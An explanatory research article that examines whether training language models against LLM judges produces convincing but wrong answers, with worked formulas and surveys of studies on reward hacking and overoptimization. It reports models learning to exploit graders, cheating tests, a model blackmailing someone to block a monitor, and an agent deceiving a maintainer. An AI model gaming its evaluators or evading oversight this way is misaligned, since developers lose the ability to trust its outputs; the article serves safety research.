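# Do convincing answers stay correct when AI models are trained to satisfy a judge?

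## Judge rewards and the difference between convincing and correct

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that scores a language model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can produce the score by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against a set of tests. Many other tasks have no answer key, so developers increasingly use a judge, usually another language model, to read and score the answers. A judge can reward only what looks right to it, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some expect capable judges to be accurate enough that convincing answers will usually be correct, while others expect training to push models toward answers that are convincing but wrong.

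### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The judge scores every answer, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the better-scoring ones slightly more probable. The next round uses new prompts, and a run may last hundreds of rounds.

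Whether an answer counts as "better-scoring" depends on the other answers in its group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes how this works in a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the policy writes eight answers and the judge accepts one, that answer gets an upward push of roughly two and a half units, and each of the other seven gets a small push down. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets a push of only a little over half a unit. If it accepts all or none, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. An accepted answer therefore gets the largest push on hard prompts, where acceptance is rare. The calculation doesn't take into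 account why the judge accepted an answer, and Gupta and Joshi note that the algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

The loop can only strengthen what the policy already does sometimes. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the method as gradual change from "sampling many answers and choosing the best ones", and warns that a model with a 0% success rate on a task has no successful answers to learn from. Likewise, a policy that never writes a particular persuasive mistake will never be rewarded for it.

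In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favor, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75. The judge saw the question and the written solution, but not the correct answer or the trained model's private reasoning. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training, as in most experiments on this subject.

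### Why developers use judges, and which kinds

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that medicine and much of science call for judgments on several criteria at once, which a right-or-wrong check cannot supply. To the tasks such a check cannot score, Kenton and colleagues add open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and questions that involve competing values. Even in programming, tests can miss problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a Google DeepMind blog post that shares the paper's title, give the example of code that passes its tests but that nobody could maintain. They also note that an AI agent's attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than a person could read in time to score it.

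The oldest kind of judge is a person, but people are slow and expensive, so developers have mostly used them to train a reward model. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model, a separate network, learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It then scores millions of answers without further human work. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that a score from the usual type of reward model is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

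A prompted language model is a more flexible judge. The developer writes the question in plain words ("is the final answer correct?") and can change the standard by editing the prompt. Some of these judges give a verdict at once, and others write out their reasoning first. A developer can also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for answers to one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form of the reward as the weighted sum of these marks. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but a model still has to judge whether an answer meets it.

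Leading developers have moved in this direction. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large Chinese model, describes using rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check and a language-model judge guided by a rubric for the rest. This judge replaces the older kind of reward model. The model being trained is also the judge, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer at the same time. Agnihotri and Kapoor list similar methods in Kimi K2 and K3. They add that none of these developers reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, meaning whether answers that get a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

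Across all of these, judges also differ in whether they see the correct solution. Some see it and only have to decide whether the answer matches. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the answer, as is usual when no answer key exists.

### Correct, convincing, and the gap between them

An answer is correct if it has the property the developer chooses to require, most often a true final result. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the developer also wants valid reasoning, a right number reached through a faulty argument ought to count as wrong. An answer is convincing if the judge accepts it, so the same answer may convince one judge and not another.

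Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a reference-free judge scores plausibility, not correctness. This is too strong as a general claim, because a judge that can solve the problem can compare the answer with its own solution, and Zhou's proposed remedy relies on this. But a judge shown a finished answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that convincing a judge is "often easier than solving the task correctly".

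Two rates describe how a judge errs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Write *a* for the policy's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. The judge then accepts

*a* × true-positive rate + (1 − *a*) × false-positive rate

of all answers. Subtract *a*, the share that deserved acceptance, and the result is the judge–truth gap, which Zhou derives in the same way:

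gap = (1 − *a*) × false-positive rate − *a* × (1 − true-positive rate).

The first term counts wrong answers that got through, and the second counts correct answers that the judge turned away.

Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Training then teaches the policy no mathematics, but changes the style and content of its mistakes until the judge accepts 80% of them.

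| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Correct and rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong and rejected | 32 | 8 |
| Accepted in total | 62 | 86 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 87% | 63% |
| Judge–truth gap | 2 points | 26 points |

Training raises the reward from 62% to 86%, but the policy still solves the same 60 problems. The share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from about one in eight to more than one in three, so the judge's approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. A developer who watched only the reward would miss this and might well be pleased with the result.

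The small gap at the start is also a little misleading, because the judge was already wrong about 14 answers in 100. Its eight false acceptances and six false rejections nearly cancelled out. A strict judge can even produce a negative gap. Zhou measured a gap of about minus four points on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions.

The formula also implies that the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, because a judge can at most accept every wrong answer. That limit is 40 points in the example and five points for a policy that is right 95% of the time. The room for deception is largest where the policy fails most often, which is also where a developer has the most to gain from training.

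### Ordinary answers and answers selected to please

A judge's performance on ordinary answers, such as those a benchmark collects once and keeps, can differ from its performance on answers that have become common because it scored them highly. In the example, the 20% measures the first and the 80% measures the second, for the same judge. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs and so measures only the first.

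A judge that errs at random can do surprisingly little damage. Gupta and Joshi explain that if mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct, they merely weaken the training signal, leaving it proportional to the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. They cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The policy still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards, though a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage because a policy can learn to write answers that trigger them.

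*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that a judge can be accurate on a policy's normal answers and still be easy to exploit. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) was 0.93 to 0.99 on normal answers, yet policies learned to exploit several of them with empty outputs such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". When two judges were compared on hard problems, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. However, the experiment was designed to produce exploitation. The researchers planted the empty strings in the policy's earlier training because it almost never wrote them unprompted, and runs without the planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The policy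 was also small. On the other hand, the judges could see the correct answer, which should have made their job easier.

A similar result appears in creative writing, without planted tricks. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason before the verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but the judges that answer at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, which the paper calls an "evaluator–rewarder gap". However, the two kinds of judge had learned their task by different methods, and the policies were scored by a larger model trained on Reddit votes. The result is therefore stronger evidence that benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to which judge will train the better policy than it is evidence about whether judges should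 reason.

Benchmark accuracy is still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test for reward models, found that accuracy on the test strongly predicted results in best-of-n selection, where a system samples n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Predicting the results of full training also required knowing whether the policy and the reward model came from the same base model.

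A judge sometimes holds up under training. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work at the company that built the judge they tested, trained a small model on mathematics using a judge about fifteen times its size, without access to the answer key. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the same training used the answer key. They checked the judge on the model's own answers throughout training and saw no sign of exploitation. This is the right measurement for the second question, and the result is good evidence that judge rewards can work. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and Gupta and Joshi list other runs in which reward and correctness diverged only around step 250 or step 450. The judge was also overconfident on problems the model mostly failed, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when 17% were.

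### Three grades of harm

If a policy learns to please its judge without being right, the mildest consequence is wasted training. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, reward from the lone judge kept rising while true accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. A developer could keep the version from the peak, but would need an answer key to find it. The paper on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a cruder case, in which an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted it. Adding a style check stopped this. Such failures waste computing time and reduce the model's ability somewhat, but anyone who reads a few outputs can usually spot them, and the most extreme ones are probably the least dangerous.

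Worse, training a model to satisfy a judge can make its errors harder for other judges to catch. Zhou trained a small model on grade-school mathematics to satisfy its own verdicts, then showed its wrong answers to judges that weren't used in training. A judge from the Llama family accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards. Acceptance rose from 76% to 92% for a judge from the Gemma family, and from 44% to 55% for a panel of three models that all had to agree. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect in open-ended tasks, where policies learned adversarial outputs that also scored well on a popular public benchmark and with judges as strong as GPT-4.1. A developer who uses a second judge to inspect the finished model may therefore be falsely reassured, and so may users, who have less time to check than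 either judge.

The most serious possibility is that a habit of pleasing graders spreads to behavior unrelated to the task. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a model rewarded often enough for getting around its users' intentions could come to act as if the ends justify the means. Experiments support this concern. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter model programming problems with faulty tests and hints about how to cheat them. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Its behavior did not worsen in this way in runs where it never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that cheating examples in as little as 1% of the earlier training data could be enough for the behavior to resurface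 during reinforcement learning and extend beyond the original kind of task.

In both experiments, the model cheated a test rather than a judge. Applying the results to judge rewards assumes that rewarding a model for a persuasive wrong answer has the same effect as rewarding it for disabling a test, which is not obvious. Disabling a test is plainly cheating, but the model may treat a persuasive mistake as an honest attempt. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that this difference could matter. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior did not appear.

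## The view that convincing answers are usually correct

People who expect judge rewards to work need only a judge that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so that training strengthens the correct ones. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended the underlying idea that evaluating work is easier than doing it, and argued that people with AI assistance should therefore be able to supervise models about as capable as they are. Beren Millidge goes further in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging outcomes is probably easy to learn and carries over to new situations better than the ability to bring those outcomes about, partly because reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they score.

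### Checking is often easier than producing

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of formal problems is likewise easier to check than to solve, and Leike sees the same pattern in everyday life. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

Leike's most relevant example is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept one. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would still agree about 62% of the time. Committees can also agree on a paper that is well written and wrong. Leike claims only that the principle holds for "the task of writing a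 paper that gets into NeurIPS", and success at that task depends on what reviewers accept, which may include incorrect papers.

Leike also gives exceptions. Buyers can't test a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor ones. Reviewing code for a hidden flaw without running it may be harder than rewriting the code from scratch.

Researchers have measured how far the principle holds for language models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a "generation–verification gap", which is positive if an answer selected from several of a model's attempts is correct more often than a single attempt. Selecting the most common answer produced a positive gap on three test sets, but counting votes is different from judging whether an argument holds. The gap may be smaller for facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that found no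 gap on a set of factual questions, though it attributes this to the particular facts tested. If the gap is smaller, a plausible reason is that a judge can redo a calculation from the page but must already know the date of a treaty to check it.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a reference-free judge. They had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge those answers without the answer key. Judges recognized correct answers more reliably on easy problems, but were not consistently better at catching wrong ones. Their ability to catch wrong answers depended instead on which model had written them, with stronger models' errors being harder to detect. Catching errors therefore gets harder as the model writing the answers improves, even if nobody trains it against the judge.

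Training adds a further difficulty because, as Leike anticipated, answers constructed to fool an evaluator "may be a lot harder to evaluate" than ordinary ones. This matters even without any intent to fool the judge, because training selects a policy's answers for their effect on the judge.

### Random errors average out

If a judge's mistakes are random, no single mistake matters much, because training averages over many thousands of verdicts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when the average points the right way. Write *p* for the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, and *J* for the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Under GRPO, in a simplified model of training,

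rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* settles the outcome. If *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise only makes this slower. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is below zero, training makes the policy worse until it is always wrong. The judge in the earlier worked example, with rates of 90% and 20%, has a *J* of 0.7. Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch at zero when they trained a small model on Python problems with artificial noise.

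Experiments suggest that models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, sometimes reversing the test results for a whole group of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the score from clean training, though given the uncertainty the loss could have been almost three points. With 30% reversed, the score fell by about two points, and with 40% it fell substantially. This is largely because reversing a group's rewards exactly reverses the push on each answer, so if a fraction *r* of groups are reversed, the average push is (1 − 2*r*) times the clean one. The average push is therefore 60% of the clean one when *r* is 20%, and zero when *r* is 50%.

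The flaw in this reasoning is the assumption that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 95% of wrong answers written in one unusual style, and 20% of other wrong answers. While that style is rare, *J* is about 0.7 and the judge looks excellent. But answers in that style are accepted more often than correct ones, so the same dynamics that remove ordinary mistakes will make the style spread.

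Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw. Without the flaw, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors in the checker delayed the improvement but didn't greatly change the final accuracy. The checker also only delayed improvement when it rejected correct answers of a particular kind. Even when it rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

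Wrongly accepting a particular kind of answer did much more harm. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and accuracy stalled because every answer earned full marks. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code and making up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. When the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number, accuracy plateaued. Accepting them on only one side led to worse results, even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

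Noisy rewards therefore train a model to answer correctly as long as correct answers score higher on average and the model can't learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. The experiments give some reason for optimism about the second condition. Phrases that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers usually disappeared before the model could exploit them. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten repaired most of the damage in runs that had stalled, though runs that had collapsed needed it on every other step. A real judge also seldom has a phrase that guarantees full marks, so its weaknesses may be harder to learn.

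### A true answer is easier to defend

Defending a true answer is easier than defending a false one, because the defender can present the evidence instead of explaining it away. If that advantage is large enough, being right is the easiest way to persuade a judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei relied on the advantage being large enough when they proposed debate, a method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner.

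Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story argued over three rounds before a judge who had not. One defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, a single adviser, or "consultant", argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

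| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge guessing between the two answers would score 50%. A model judge that could read the story scored about 92%.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 32 arguments and picking the one another model rated most convincing (best-of-n selection), without using an answer key. Judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. This is probably the best experimental support for the optimistic view.

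With a single adviser, the same selection made verdicts less accurate. Advisers who had the wrong answer gained more from the selection, perhaps because they had more room to improve. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority vote raised accuracy by four points in debate, but slightly lowered it with one adviser. Repeated votes can remove random errors, but not a mistake the judge makes every time. An ordinary judge reward is more like the single-adviser setup than the debate, because nobody argues against the policy's answer.

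However, the comparison is not quite fair to judge rewards, because a policy in training can give the answer it thinks is right instead of having to defend a false one half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this more realistic setup, which they call open consultancy, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The adviser's preferred answer was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong, so it was usually right when the adviser was right and usually wrong when the adviser was wrong.

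That result shows how both views can describe the same judge. If a judge believes an adviser who is right 85% of the time, 85% of the convincing answers are correct, as the optimists say. But the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are about the same, so *J* is close to zero and training on its verdicts gives the policy almost no information about which answers are right. Most of the answers are correct because the model could already answer most of the questions correctly.

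Judges in the same study caught many more of the adviser's wrong answers when it faced an opponent, but this also led them to reject some correct ones. Results for debate were mixed across nine tasks. It always beat an adviser with a randomly assigned answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see the relevant text. In mathematics, science and other tasks where everyone had the same information, it improved little or not at all on the judge alone. In the story experiments, much of the correct side's advantage may have come from the verified quotations, and some from the debaters' earlier training in honesty. Khan and colleagues noticed that models with the wrong answer often conceded, and a model trained to win might stop doing so.

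In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a judge's verdicts to train the debaters, which neither of the studies above did. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about stories, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. When they trained the model as a lone adviser instead, the judge voted for it about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate. The trained adviser also tended to repeat the same quotations, while the trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training.

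The debater's success carried over to a different judge much better than the adviser's did. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.98 for the debater and 0.51 for the adviser, which suggests that the adviser was learning one particular judge's preferences. Rebuttals seemed to contribute little to debate's advantage. Judges were 77% accurate with debates, 75% accurate when they read two separate advisers' cases together, and 68% accurate with one adviser alone. Most of the benefit came from seeing a case for each answer, which an ordinary judge reward could copy fairly easily.

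A later study supports side-by-side comparison, though the effect is smaller than its headline figure. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and asked one model to judge between its own answer and the other's. They report a net accuracy gain of 24.6 points. Judges adopted the other answer about 56% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. The reported gain is the difference between these rates, which is *J*, and a value of about 0.25 is positive but modest. Since the judge's original answer was right about half the time, after the comparison it chose correctly in roughly 62% of pairs, a gain of 12 points.

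Kim and Khashabi also presented the opposing answer as a user's objection in conversation. In this setting, longer reasoning was more persuasive whether or not it was right. Models abandoned a correct answer 16% of the time when the objection gave only a different answer, and 45% of the time when it included a full but mistaken argument. Full arguments also led models to correct more of their own mistakes, so on balance they helped slightly. But a policy that has learned to argue in detail for every answer would also be more persuasive on the questions it gets wrong.

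### Judges improve along with the models they grade

A judge that can't follow today's arguments may be much more capable after the next round of model development. Developers can use each new model to grade its successor, which will be only slightly more capable, or have the model being trained judge itself, as DeepSeek does. Leike points to an OpenAI experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in a text than they found unaided, even though the model was not superhuman at the task.

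There is good evidence that stronger models make better judges, but the benefit depends on the task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judging ability rose steadily with problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on the hardest ones, it helped only past a threshold. In some cases, GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model. As the model being trained improves, its mistakes also become harder to spot, so a better judge may only keep pace with it.

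How the developer uses the judge also matters. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, stronger judges were clearly more accurate than weaker ones after a debate, but hardly more accurate after hearing from a single adviser. Those models are several generations old, and a modern judge might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable judge will automatically resist a one-sided case.

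### Gains on independent tests

The most direct argument for judge rewards is that models trained on them sometimes do better on tests that don't involve the judge. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics run, for example, training with judge rewards almost matched training with the answer key. Optimists can also cite a failed attempt to replicate a well-known experiment in which human feedback seemed to teach models to mislead.

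*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a system for grading with rubrics, reports a small success outside mathematics. Its researchers trained a model for 50 steps on rubric scores from Gemini 3 Flash, which cost about $12. They then tested the model on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a model has followed instructions about things like punctuation. The model held steady or improved on eight of nine types of instruction, with gains of up to 4.5 points. Persuasive writing can't sway the program, so these gains are real, but they don't show that the model became better at answering difficult questions correctly. The rubric score itself rose and then fell during training, and a check with a second judge was inconclusive. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also observes that these methods depend on the quality of their criteria, so success with one rubric is weak evidence that another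 will work.

Plesner and colleagues provide a stronger result, because they compared judge rewards directly with real tests. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model again, this time basing the reward on a language model's prediction of whether each program would pass. This judge could read the tests but not run them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score on new problems, measured by running the tests, rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.871. Training on real test results reached 0.900, so training with the judge achieved more than 90% of that improvement. Some of the gain may have come from learning to format and finish answers properly, which the reward also encouraged. The judge also had more information than most judges do, because it could read the tests.

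In the same experiment with a 4-billion-parameter judge, half the size of the policy, the policy's score instead peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but a smaller share of the programs that the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted were correct. With only one run per judge, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the researchers did not establish how the policy earned the extra reward. The decline fits Leike's concession that "at some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators", though here the evaluator was a model and the decline began within the first few dozen steps.

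## The view that training finds the convincing wrong answers

Google DeepMind's oversight team also saw reward rise and accuracy fall in every run it trained on a single judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that a model strongly optimized against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit that source's flaws unless developers add something to training to prevent it.

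Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, has a similar worry about AI training in general. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on lectures he and Geoffrey Hinton gave in Toronto in November 2026, in which they warned that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Christiano's example was a safety test in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then invented a user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The agent was trying to persuade a person during a task, not a judge during training, so the case is only indirect evidence about training with a judge.

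Christiano does see value in better judges. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Searching for the highest score

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to see how optimization can defeat an accurate judge. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, and the judge scores them 0.8. Another 88% are plainly wrong and score 0.2. The remaining 2% are wrong but very convincing to the judge, and score 0.95. If the judge accepts everything above 0.5, it classifies 98% of randomly sampled answers correctly, which would be an excellent benchmark result.

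Suppose we sample n answers and keep the one the judge rates highest. That answer is correct only if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no convincing wrong ones. The chance of this is 0.98ⁿ − 0.88ⁿ, which is the chance of drawing no convincing wrong answers minus the chance of drawing only plainly wrong ones.

| Answers sampled | Winner is correct | Winner is convincing but wrong | Winner is plainly wrong | Winner's average score |
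|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 54% | 18% | 28% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | almost never | 0.93 |

At first the judge helps a lot by filtering out plainly wrong answers, and accuracy peaks at about 60% when n is 17. After that, extra samples mostly add chances to draw a convincing mistake, and accuracy falls almost to where it started. The average score rises throughout, so the scores don't show when accuracy starts to fall.

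The result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If convincing wrong answers make up only 0.02% of samples, accuracy at n = 100 is about 98%, and the optimists are right. At that rate, accuracy falls to 14% only at about 10,000 samples. Accuracy depends roughly on the number of samples multiplied by the share of convincing wrong answers, so the dispute is largely about how common such answers are and how extensively training searches for them.

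The difficulty of the problem matters too. If only 0.1% of answers are correct and 2% are convincing but wrong, accuracy does not exceed 2% at any n, because the search nearly always reaches a convincing mistake first. A judge that works well on problems the policy often solves may therefore be useless on problems the policy rarely solves, even though the judge's biases are the same.

### Quality, bias and noise

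Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the judge's error that comes from consistently overrating or underrating some feature of the answer, such as length or a confident tone. Noise is the part that no feature of the answer predicts. If the plainly wrong answers in the example get the score they deserve, bias adds 0.75 to the scores of the convincing wrong ones.

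Selection rewards all three parts, but noise does limited harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve. For each point of extra score, the expected gain in true quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, only half of any improvement in the score is real, but choosing a higher-scoring answer still never makes the expected result worse.

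Bias does more harm than noise, because a policy can learn to write whatever the judge favors. Bias also matters relatively more as training goes on. Once most of the answers to a prompt are equally good, their scores differ only because of bias and noise, and the policy can learn only from the bias.

Wang and colleagues tested this by adding biases to a judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric scores from a 27-billion-parameter judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of itself or a certain format. They tried each feature on two sets of prompts, one about following instructions and one about health. In six of the eight settings, the model learned the feature and its rubric score, excluding the bonus, leveled off or fell. In the health run that rewarded self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on a medical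 benchmark after training, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus.

The exploitation began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. It tended to begin sooner when the feature had accompanied good answers early in training, because rewards for those answers also made the feature more common. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare phrases attached to wrong answers usually disappeared. In the two settings with no exploitation, Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. The bonus was large and deliberate, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens once a judge has a serious bias than of how many judges have one.

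### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true quality rises and falls under optimization. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

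They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n selection it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 for 10 samples and 3.6 for 100. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed

best-of-n selection: gain = *d* (α − β*d*)

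reinforcement learning: gain = *d* (α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Near the start, α dominates and quality rises. The β term then grows until it outweighs the improvement. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it continued to hold when they went to 60,000.

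Bell-shaped noise alone can't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had seen in training. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Some of their findings support the optimists. The harmful β term shrank smoothly as reward models grew, and more training data also helped. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. But the experiment measured only the gap between a small reward model and the larger model it was trained to imitate. It left out any flaws in the larger model, which would correspond to the ways people can be fooled. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward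 model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. However, it used GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality, and those are also an imperfect standard.

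### Why the top of the scale matters most

Average accuracy gives every answer equal weight, but training doesn't. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a known result about the policy that does best under such a penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

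where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy's answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of those answers makes up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the whole lower half makes up less than 1%. Errors in the lower half then hardly matter, while errors in the top tenth largely decide the outcome.

Because of the exponential, rarity also protects less against convincing mistakes than it does in best-of-n selection. In the earlier example, where convincing mistakes are 2% of answers and score 0.15 higher than correct ones, they become as common as correct answers when λ falls to about 0.09. If they are a hundred times rarer, this happens at about 0.024, which is a penalty only about four times weaker. However, the formula describes the end point of perfect training. A real policy learns only from answers it writes,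 and at a rate of 0.02%, only about one in 600 groups of eight answers would contain a convincing mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a judge correctly ranks just the best 10% of answers, a moderate amount of training gives nearly ideal results, even if the judge misjudges the rest. But they assume that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally bad answers always get the same score. Convincing wrong answers violate this assumption. To rank the top tenth correctly, a judge must also keep every bad answer out of it, which the judge in the example fails to do.

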